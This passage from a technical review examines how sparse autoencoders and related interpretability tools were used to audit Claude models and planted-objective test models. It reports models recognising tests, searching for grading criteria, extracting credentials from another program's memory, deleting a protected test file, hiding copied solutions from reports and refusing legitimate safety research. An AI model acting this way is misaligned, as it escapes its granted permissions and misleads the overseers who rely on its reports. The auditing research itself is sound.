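AI developers can train sparse autoencoders on models that nobody outside the company can run. Anthropic has done this for several of its Claude models and describes the results in system cards, the documents it publishes with each release. These cards are the main public record of how latents contribute to audits of the most capable models. The closest counterpart from another developer is OpenAI's attribution study of misaligned completions. Anthropic does not disclose parameter counts, so its results cannot show the effect of model size.

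### Claude Sonnet 4.5: comparing two snapshots

The interpretability work in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first of its kind in the company's system cards, addressed a problem with Anthropic's behavioural tests. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in 100 honeypot scenarios, which are designed to tempt a model to do so, but in more than 80% of its responses it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. It might therefore behave worse when it believes a situation is real.

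The researchers trained one SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training. They checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then used it to compare an early stage of post-training (the training that turns a raw model into an assistant) with the final model. For each set of test scenarios, they ranked latents by how much their average activation had risen. Latents for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety each reached the top ten on at least one set of misalignment tests. On the honeypots, they measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase cannot come from the model's own remarks about being tested. Some latents have identification numbers above one million, so the SAE has at least a million latents.

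Anthropic then steered against 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were latents, including the four above and six others related to ideas such as fantasy or living in a simulation. The other four were contrastive vectors, which, like the refusal direction, can be computed without an SAE. Each was the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as one describing an AI undergoing testing and one describing an AI having a conversation.

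| Scenarios | Misaligned actions without steering | With a direction inhibited |
|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | 0 | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 0 | 0 |

Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often on the honeypots. Ten random latents, inhibited at the same strength, had a smaller effect on these remarks and produced no misaligned actions. This control makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation for the honeypot result. The sabotage result is much weaker, because one case in 50 is compatible with a true rate from under 0.1% to about 11%.

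The latents predicted the model's unsteered behaviour poorly. Anthropic took 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, which misbehaved more often, and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the four main latents distinguished aligned from misaligned responses only slightly better than chance. Che and Li found a similar gap in Gemma, where steering latents had a large effect but their natural activations explained little.

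The ranking also suggests that the model may have improved partly because post-training made it more cautious, as well as better at recognising tests. On the honeypot prompts, the latent with the second-largest increase represented refusals and cautious responses, and the fifth represented harmful "how to" requests. Neither was among the ten latents that the researchers inhibited. Inhibiting the refusal latent would have helped to separate the effect of caution from that of recognising tests.

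### Claude Opus 4.6: reading latents, steering with other vectors

By February 2026, developers were using SAE latents for more purposes but relying on them less in causal tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used its latents to interpret individual transcripts, monitor part of post-training and compare snapshots of the model. To steer against evaluation awareness (the recognition that a situation is a test), they used only contrastive vectors, which they applied at every layer.

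One case shows why it is risky to infer a cause from an active latent. A tool gave the model a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, 492 instead of 491, and the model wrote that the tool had returned 491. Latents for bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to deceive. The researchers traced the answer with an attribution graph, a map of how features influence each other and the output. They built the graph with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that can cover several layers. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and this earlier result influenced the output more than the tool's answer did. The deception latents became active after the model had written 491, so they could not have caused it. They may still show that the model represented its report as misleading.

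Monitoring with latents also produced estimates of how common certain states were. A class of evaluation-awareness latents activated for relevant reasons on about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement-learning transcripts, and a latent for panic and anxiety did so on about 1 in 200. The first figure is at best a lower bound, because it includes only what those latents detect.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

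Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes the most detailed use of latents in any of these audits. The SAE again covers one layer, about two thirds of the way through, and comes from a post-training snapshot. The researchers sometimes used gradient-based attribution to find causally important latents, and sometimes started with latents whose labels seemed relevant or that were active during bad behaviour.

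The monitoring had five steps:

1. Use pairs of contrasting texts to find latents for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks.
2. Sample transcripts from post-training at intervals and record each latent's highest activation on each transcript.
3. Flag transcripts on which that maximum is in the top 1%, compared with a calibration set.
4. Have a Claude model group the flagged transcripts and discard uninteresting groups, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept.
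5. Filter the rest for worrying behaviour and review the worst groups by hand.

The third step flags many harmless transcripts by design. If 20 latents were independent, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold ($1 - 0.99^{20}$). Using the maximum also makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged, because each latent has more chances to reach a high value. If tokens were independent, a threshold that flags 1% of transcripts of a given length would flag about 10% of transcripts ten times as long. Most of the useful selection therefore happens in the last two steps, which depend on a Claude model's judgement.

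The monitoring found real problems. In one episode, a latent for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched its file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug in the training task left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it made this plan. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. The company sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but it never used latent activations as a training signal. Penalising a latent directly could teach a model to behave the same way without activating it.

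Anthropic does not report how many transcripts it sampled, how many latents it monitored or what share of flags proved relevant. It describes latents in eight episodes: three from the monitoring, two of overly aggressive behaviour, two of covering up wrongdoing and one of deleting a test file. Most or all came from early versions of the model. The researchers chose them as notable cases, so the episodes show what the method can find but not how often it misses something.

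### Suppressing and amplifying the same latent

One of the aggressive episodes led to the most informative steering result. A user had asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the credentials for signing were missing. The model searched for them and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A latent that Anthropic labels "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout, and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

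The researchers generated new continuations of this one transcript while steering with the latent. When they suppressed it, the model pursued the task by ordinary means, without considering the search. Moderate amplification also reduced the search, but because the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and refusals predominated only at higher strengths.

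Anthropic thinks that such latents represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. A little amplification brings the action to mind, while a lot of it triggers refusal. Let $a$ be the chance that the model considers the action and $r$ the chance that it then refuses. The chance that it takes the action is

$$P = a\,(1 - r)$$

With invented numbers, this is enough to produce the rise and fall:

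| Steering | $a$ | $r$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| None | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| Moderately amplified | 80% | 15% | 68% |
| Strongly amplified | 95% | 90% | About 10% |

An auditor who tried only moderate amplification would conclude that the latent promotes the action, and one who tried only strong amplification would conclude the opposite. If auditors measured only whether the action occurs, suppression and strong amplification would also look the same. An audit should therefore test several strengths in both directions and count refusals separately from other ways of avoiding the action.

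As with other steering results, amplifying the latent does not show that it normally produces refusals. It was active in the original transcript, but the model carried on. Anthropic also steers by adding the same vector at every token, whereas this latent was naturally active only occasionally.

To support the negative association, Anthropic compared the latent's direction with emotion vectors. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at a cosine similarity of 0.13. This similarity is well above chance, but each of these emotions accounts for less than 2% of the direction's squared length. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by separating the two supposed parts and steering with each one.

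Latents did less well in a broader experiment on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic's researchers cut real coding transcripts just before such an action and generated new continuations while steering with a large panel of latents, emotion vectors and persona vectors, which represent character traits such as caution. They found three groups with reliable causal effects, all made up of emotion or persona vectors. Steering towards calm emotions made destructive actions more likely, while steering towards frustration or a perfectionist persona made them less likely, apparently because the model deliberated more. Testing only latents might have missed these effects.

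| Model | Layer with an SAE | Steering with latents | Steering with other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Middle | Ten latents for fiction, fakery and similar ideas | Four contrastive vectors |
| Opus 4.6 | About two thirds deep | None reported | Evaluation awareness and refusal |
| Mythos Preview | About two thirds deep | Latents for rule-breaking actions, and a panel for destructive ones | Emotions, personas and evaluation awareness |

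### Latents whose effects change during training

Anthropic also tried to explain why post-training made some bad behaviour more common. Researchers cut off transcripts just before a misaligned action and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour had increased the most, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly. But they could seldom link these changes to particular latents, because the causal effect of a latent often changed during post-training. They also found no clear relationship between a latent's effect and how much its activation had changed.

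A simplified calculation shows why this is a problem. Suppose a latent contributes its activation $z$ times its effect per unit, $c$, to some behaviour. Between an early snapshot (0) and a later one (1), the contribution changes by

$$c_1 z_1 - c_0 z_0 = c_0\,(z_1 - z_0) + z_1\,(c_1 - c_0)$$

Comparing activations measures only $z_1 - z_0$. If the activation rises from 2 to 3 while the effect per unit falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the latent's contribution drops from 1.0 to 0.3. A ranking by activation would list this latent as one that training had strengthened.

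This weakens part of the argument about Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reasoned that because the latent for fake content became more active during training, and inhibiting it increased misbehaviour, this increase in activity was probably partly responsible for the model's improvement. The size of that contribution depends on whether the latent's effect stayed the same. Anthropic's tests suggest the effects of these directions changed, since inhibiting them raised misaligned actions much more in the early snapshot than in the final one.

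Stable reconstruction error and sparsity cannot rule out such changes, because both describe how well the dictionary represents activations, not what later layers do with them. An audit of an early snapshot is therefore weak evidence about the released model, even if the same latents are active in both. Developers need to repeat the steering and ablation tests on the final version. Judging by the earlier estimates for searches, this should take little compute compared with training.

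Searching the training data for key phrases and commands was much simpler and sometimes worked better. Anthropic used it to trace some of the behaviour to examples that had directly rewarded something similar. Outside auditors cannot do this without the training data.

### The June and September cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, was published in June and makes less use of latents. In the monitoring cases it describes, a probe for an emotion or a type of behaviour typically flagged a transcript. Researchers then read the activations with natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description. A probe for boredom unexpectedly caught a coding agent copying from a reference solution in the project's history. The agent did not mention the solution in its final report.

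Much of this work concerned grader awareness, the model's representation that something will score its work. The researchers tried to measure it with sparse autoencoders and failed. Anthropic suggests that the autoencoders may have no latent for such a complex concept, or that its procedure for interpreting latents may not recognise one. It proposes using more targeted data both to train the autoencoders and to interpret their latents. For causal tests, the researchers used contrastive vectors at every layer. Steering against grader awareness reduced some of the model's habits of presentation, such as declaring that it had followed its instructions, and lowered its scores in training.

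This was the second such failure. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, written descriptions of its activations referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens. The SAE had active latents for knowingly breaking rules but none for grading. Anthropic was inclined to trust the descriptions and suspected that the SAE's dictionary was too small. The earlier warning about concepts without a latent therefore applies to some of the most capable models too.

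Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has about five pages on model internals, compared with more than 30 in April. The June summary cited interpretability as evidence that the model knew when it was breaking rules, but the September summary relies on behavioural tests, monitoring of the model's use within the company and outside testing, and contains no finding from model internals.

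### The few results about refusal

Most of these investigations concern deception, cheating or evaluation awareness. A study of unnecessary refusals in Opus 4.6 is the closest to the refusal audits in earlier sections. When users asked for help with legitimate AI safety research, the model refused 14% of the time, down from around 60% for the previous generation. Anthropic examined a request for code that would make test prompts look more realistic. Latents for harmful, illegal and deceptive behaviour were active on the request, before the model began its response. This suggests that the model refused because it represented the request as harmful.

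The timing makes these latents better candidates for the cause than the deception latents in the tool-result case, but the evidence is still correlational. Ablating them and generating new responses would show whether the refusal depended on them. Anthropic also considered whether the model's stated reason was a cover story, and found no latents for concealment or false excuses beyond those already active on the prompt. This is only weak reassurance, given the missing latents for grader awareness.

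In a separate experiment, Anthropic inhibited refusal vectors (contrastive vectors, not latents) while Opus 4.6 answered practical biology questions. Accuracy did not change significantly, so the researchers found no sign in this test that refusal made the model appear less knowledgeable than it was. The experiment did not measure whether the model would comply with harmful requests.

In another case, a researcher placed harmful content in an earlier response from Mythos 5, and the model refused to continue it. Written descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly mentioned a test, but its response did not. Anthropic acknowledges that this example cannot show whether suspicion of a test contributed to the refusal. None of these three cases includes an ablation of latents, so they do not show that the causal findings from small open models hold for large commercial ones.

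### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has not released the weights of these models or the dictionaries, so readers cannot test a latent's label on new text, ablate the latent or train a second dictionary. They see only the label for each chosen latent, some texts that activate it and the words it promotes. Outside groups have tested the models' behaviour, but evaluation awareness can undermine those tests too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments.

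Published criticism of SAEs is based on open models but applies here too. A latent labelled "strategic manipulation" could respond mainly to certain words, like the supposed reasoning latents that Ma and colleagues tested. The examples in a system card cannot rule this out. Korznikov and colleagues' results with partly random dictionaries are another reason not to rely on a convincing label. Anthropic describes one SAE per model and does not report repeating its findings with a second seed.

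Claude models also do much of the labelling and filtering, and may share blind spots with the model under audit. Anthropic tested one version of this problem by asking models to score the same transcripts under different authorship labels. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were measurably more lenient when told that Claude had written a transcript. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The Opus result is encouraging about favouritism, whether deliberate or accidental, but it does not show whether the filter misses kinds of bad behaviour that no Claude model recognises.

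The audits show that a developer can train a wide dictionary for one layer of a frontier model, use it across snapshots and find problems before release, but not that this works for every layer or that latents account for refusal in such models. Outsiders could check more without receiving the weights. Anthropic could publish how many transcripts and latents it monitored and how many flags were false alarms. It could also let approved researchers submit their own prompts, see which latents are active and request ablations, including of random latents for comparison.

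## Deciding whether a sparse autoencoder is worth using over cheaper methods

Anthropic's audits found real problems by looking at latents, but they rarely show whether a cheaper method would have found the same ones. The choice of method depends on whether an auditor wants to find a problem that nobody has described yet, detect a known one, or change how the model behaves.

### Finding an unknown problem

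To compare methods for finding unknown problems, researchers plant a problem in a model and ask auditors to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test. Its model exploited the errors of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model was first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It was then trained further to act on 47 of them while hiding the reason.

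Three of four human teams found the hidden objective, but it is unclear how much SAEs help with this task. Sam Marks, the lead researcher, later noted that searching the training data by meaning had proved a good baseline. Bricken and colleagues (2025) then replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the fictional documents. The SAE may therefore have been an elaborate way to search its own training text.

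Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared many more methods on many more planted problems. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

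| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

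The three best tools are black-box, meaning they don't read activations. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering in a chat. Prefilling fixes the first words of the model's answer. In the versions with generated prompts, another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the tool runs them all at once. This seems to be what helped, since the same techniques gave the agent no advantage when it had to write the prompts itself.

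The gains were mostly on models trained on documents, where text completion with generated prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The SAE, Goodfire's single-layer one for Llama 3.3 70B, provided little benefit on any type of model. The agent received a fixed list of latents active on 50 generic prompts, after a Claude model had removed incoherent groups and latents about syntax. The list did help expose one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation, raising the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but with either of two black-box tools the agent succeeded in 15.

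This was a narrow test of what an SAE can do, because the agent could not choose the prompts, ablate latents or use attribution. The SAE may also have lacked latents for whatever the later training added, since Goodfire had trained it on the original Llama.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that accurate tools often failed to help the agent. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE list included latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and missed behaviours that the chat-only agents usually found. Developers could therefore overestimate a tool if they test only whether its output contains the right evidence.

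Haiku 4.5 was the only agent tested, and a more capable one might use these tools better. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because this kind of narrow training changes only a small, readable part of a model's representations.

Trying varied prompts first also makes sense because it takes less compute than training an SAE. A batch of 100 prompts produces at most 12,800 tokens. By the formula in the section on search costs, a 70-billion-parameter model could generate these in about 5 GPU-seconds, or perhaps a few minutes in practice. By the same arithmetic, training an SAE for one layer on 3 billion tokens would take about 300 GPU-hours.

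### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of a token and writes a short description $t$. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild $h$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \mathrm{Reconstructor}(t)\big\|_2^2, \qquad t \sim \mathrm{Verbaliser}(h)$$

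Like an SAE, the method aims for accurate reconstruction, but it encodes the activations as text instead of a few active latents. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from readable language. The trained autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

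The descriptions often contain false details. For example, a description of a text about Korean history might name a source that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recur across several tokens are more likely to be true.

The researchers compared this method with an SAE on the model that exploited reward-model errors. They trained a natural language autoencoder and an SAE on the same layer, using generic text without the fictional documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools.

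With the natural language autoencoder, the agent could identify the root cause without seeing any of the model's training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any combination. It revealed latents for individual errors, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have known errors. When the agent could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fictional documents, neither tool improved on the search, which already worked well.

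The natural language autoencoder had an advantage because it began as a copy of the audited model, whose weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. An auditor of a real model could have the same advantage, so the comparison is still informative. A bigger concern is that the comparison covers only one model with one planted problem. The results also depended on the layer, as natural language autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific errors but not reward models.

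They also need a lot of computing. The reinforcement-learning stage for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. By the earlier formulas, collecting 3 billion tokens from that model and training a 65,536-latent SAE on one layer would take about 120 GPU-hours. The gap is much larger after training, because each description is about 500 tokens long. Describing one activation therefore takes roughly 500 times as much computing as processing one token with the model and the SAE together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

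The two methods can therefore complement each other. An auditor can scan long transcripts with an SAE, then read descriptions of the few tokens that look suspicious. Descriptions can also suggest explanations for latents, and the auditor can then test those explanations. When Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool result, for example, descriptions suggested the explanation that the attribution graph then supported.

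### Detecting a known problem

If an auditor knows what to look for and has labelled examples, a linear probe is the obvious alternative to an SAE. It scores an activation $h$ as $w \cdot h + b$ and learns the weights $w$ and offset $b$ from the examples. This takes one dot product per token, whereas the encoder of a 65,536-latent SAE normally takes 65,536.

A comparison by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues contributed to Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to give SAE research a lower priority. They tested whether probes on Gemma 2 9B could detect harmful intent, even when a jailbreak disguised it. The data also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as counting the words in a dangerous instruction. The researchers trained the probes on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others.

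The linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data but did worse than the linear probe on new data. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap between the two probes.

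Part of the problem was the reconstruction error. A probe on the reconstruction $\hat h$ computes

$$w \cdot \hat h + b = w \cdot h + b - w \cdot e$$

so it cannot use information that exists only in $e$. For the original Gemma Scope SAE, using the reconstruction cost the probe 0.002 AUROC on familiar data but 0.048 on new data.

The SAE did help find a flaw in the training data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to detect question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed this and other differences before training the final probes, so some of the linear probe's success is due to the SAE. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods found such flaws about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, adds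 that SAE probes did not consistently perform better even in difficult conditions.

Later evidence mostly agrees. In *ObserverBench* (2026), a linear probe on Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.983, compared with 0.953 for a probe on 127 latents and 0.954 for one on the whole SAE reconstruction. Since the last two scores are nearly equal, information missing from the reconstruction seems to explain most of the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues show how weak baselines can make SAEs look better. Some studies compare latents with a probe on the last token alone, and the latents' advantage shrinks when the ordinary probe can also combine information from several tokens.

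An SAE is more clearly useful when there are no unsafe examples to train on. Chen and colleagues' detectors did worse than supervised probes, but they mostly did well enough to be useful for kinds of harm that nobody has collected examples of yet.

### Changing behaviour

Early comparisons of steering also went against SAEs. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) reported that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and Smith and colleagues cite this result as one reason they changed priorities. A 2026 benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues review tested steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation on SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, though, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. O'Brien and colleagues also found that steering with SAE features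 reduced the model's general ability.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, got better results by choosing latents differently. Their method, CC-Delta, uses pairs of prompts: a harmful request by itself, and the same request inside a jailbreak. It has four steps:

1. Average each latent's activation over the tokens of the request in both prompts, ignoring the text that the jailbreak adds, and take the difference.
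2. Keep the latents whose difference is consistently positive or consistently negative across many pairs, using a statistical test that corrects for the large number of latents.
3. Rank these latents by their median difference divided by its standard deviation, and keep the top ones.
4. Steer by adding back, on average, what the jailbreak took away.

If $S$ is the set of chosen latents, $\delta_i$ is latent $i$'s average difference, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and $\alpha$ is the strength, the model receives

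$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i\, d_i$$

The sum does not depend on the prompt, so a developer can compute it once and then add it as a fixed vector without running the SAE. This is still dense steering, which adds a vector to the whole activation, but the SAE helped choose the vector.

The invented latents from the first section show what this choice changes. Suppose jailbreaks lower the "dangerous request" latent, with direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$, by 2 on average, and raise the "question" latent, with direction $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, by 1. If reconstruction were perfect, the ordinary difference between average activations would be $(1.2, 1.6, -1, 0)$, and steering with it would also suppress the "question" feature. If that latent rises in only some jailbreaks, the statistical test can drop it, which leaves a steering vector of $(1.2, 1.6, 0, 0)$.

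Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They chose the latents using five kinds of jailbreak and then tested the method on 13, including one in which another model repeatedly revises the prompt based on the target's answers. On all four models, CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better than the standard form of dense steering. It also preserved general knowledge, instruction following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other.

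Tests on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the result came from how the latents were selected. Comparing whole prompts instead of matching tokens gave a worse balance between safety and usefulness, as did ranking latents only by the size of their difference. With both changes, the model became safe but much less useful. When token matching was applied to ordinary dense steering, increasing the steering strength no longer made the model safer. Effective steering often needed tens or hundreds of latents, which may help explain why earlier studies that steered with only a few got poor results.

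These results make SAEs worth considering for steering, but they are not always the best choice. A training-based defence reached higher peak safety on three of the four models, although developers could not adjust its strength after training. Stronger steering with CC-Delta also made the models worse at following instructions. Before trying either method, a developer should check whether a system prompt is enough, since in O'Brien and colleagues' study a system prompt made the model safer with almost no loss of general knowledge.

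### The debate over research priorities

Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind did the harmful-intent study, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers should judge tools by how well they do on practical tasks. In early 2024 his team was mainly trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately and in a more readable form, and he thinks it learned little from this. Testing SAEs on tasks with measurable results was more productive. He concluded that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knows which concept to study.

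One of his examples, the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, supports using sparse autoencoders alongside cheaper methods. He credits a vector computed from a single pair of prompts with reducing the model's awareness of being tested, but inhibiting latents also worked, and only the latents showed what had changed during training.

Marks disputes what the probe comparison shows. He argues that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe, because a classifier that uses only a few clear concepts need not generalise better. He would prefer to test whether people can improve a classifier by reading the latents and removing those that look irrelevant. Nanda replied that harmful intent is a concept safety researchers care about, so such a large gap still counts against SAEs. Nanda's view also rested on several other disappointing results.

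Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems. He expects more from cases where no dataset can isolate the behaviour of concern. For example, it may be hard to collect examples that distinguish a model reporting what it believes from one reporting what people believe. A commenter doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

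Labelled prompts are plentiful for training a detector of harmful requests, so Marks's argument gives little reason to use an SAE for that task. It applies better to finding out why a model refuses. Legal, moral and safety reasons often apply to the same request, so it is hard to build a dataset in which only one of them is present. An SAE offers separate candidate features for these reasons that an auditor can ablate, although the auditor still has to show that the features' labels are correct.

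Methods other than SAEs also allow unsupervised discovery, in which researchers do not say in advance what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Natural language autoencoders showed that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it answered, which led Anthropic to faulty training data in which only the prompts had been translated. An auditor who had to begin with a specific question would probably not have asked about this. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a co-author of the Google DeepMind study, compares SAEs to clustering algorithms and doubts whether they suggest better explanations than methods that need no initial training. The results so far with planted behaviours support his doubt.

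### Choosing a method

The table applies only to auditors who can run the model. The case for an SAE is stronger when a suitable one is already public, because the auditor then avoids most of the cost.

| Task | Cheapest adequate method | What a sparse autoencoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Find an unknown problem | Many varied prompts, including text completion and prefilling | Occasional leads |
| Trace a problem to its source | Search of the training data, if available | Little in the tests so far |
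| Find a problem that the model does not put into words | No cheap method; a natural language autoencoder did best in one test | A fast scan of long transcripts and a check on the written descriptions |
| Detect harmful requests, with labelled examples | Linear probe | Help with finding flaws in the examples |
| Detect unsafe inputs, without unsafe examples | No clear winner | A detector that learns from safe inputs alone |
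| Make a model more resistant to jailbreaks | A system prompt, then dense steering | A more selective steering vector |
| Test how much refusal depends on one direction | Ablation of the refusal direction | A way to divide the direction into parts |
| Explain which concepts cause a refusal | None established | Candidate concepts to test by ablation |
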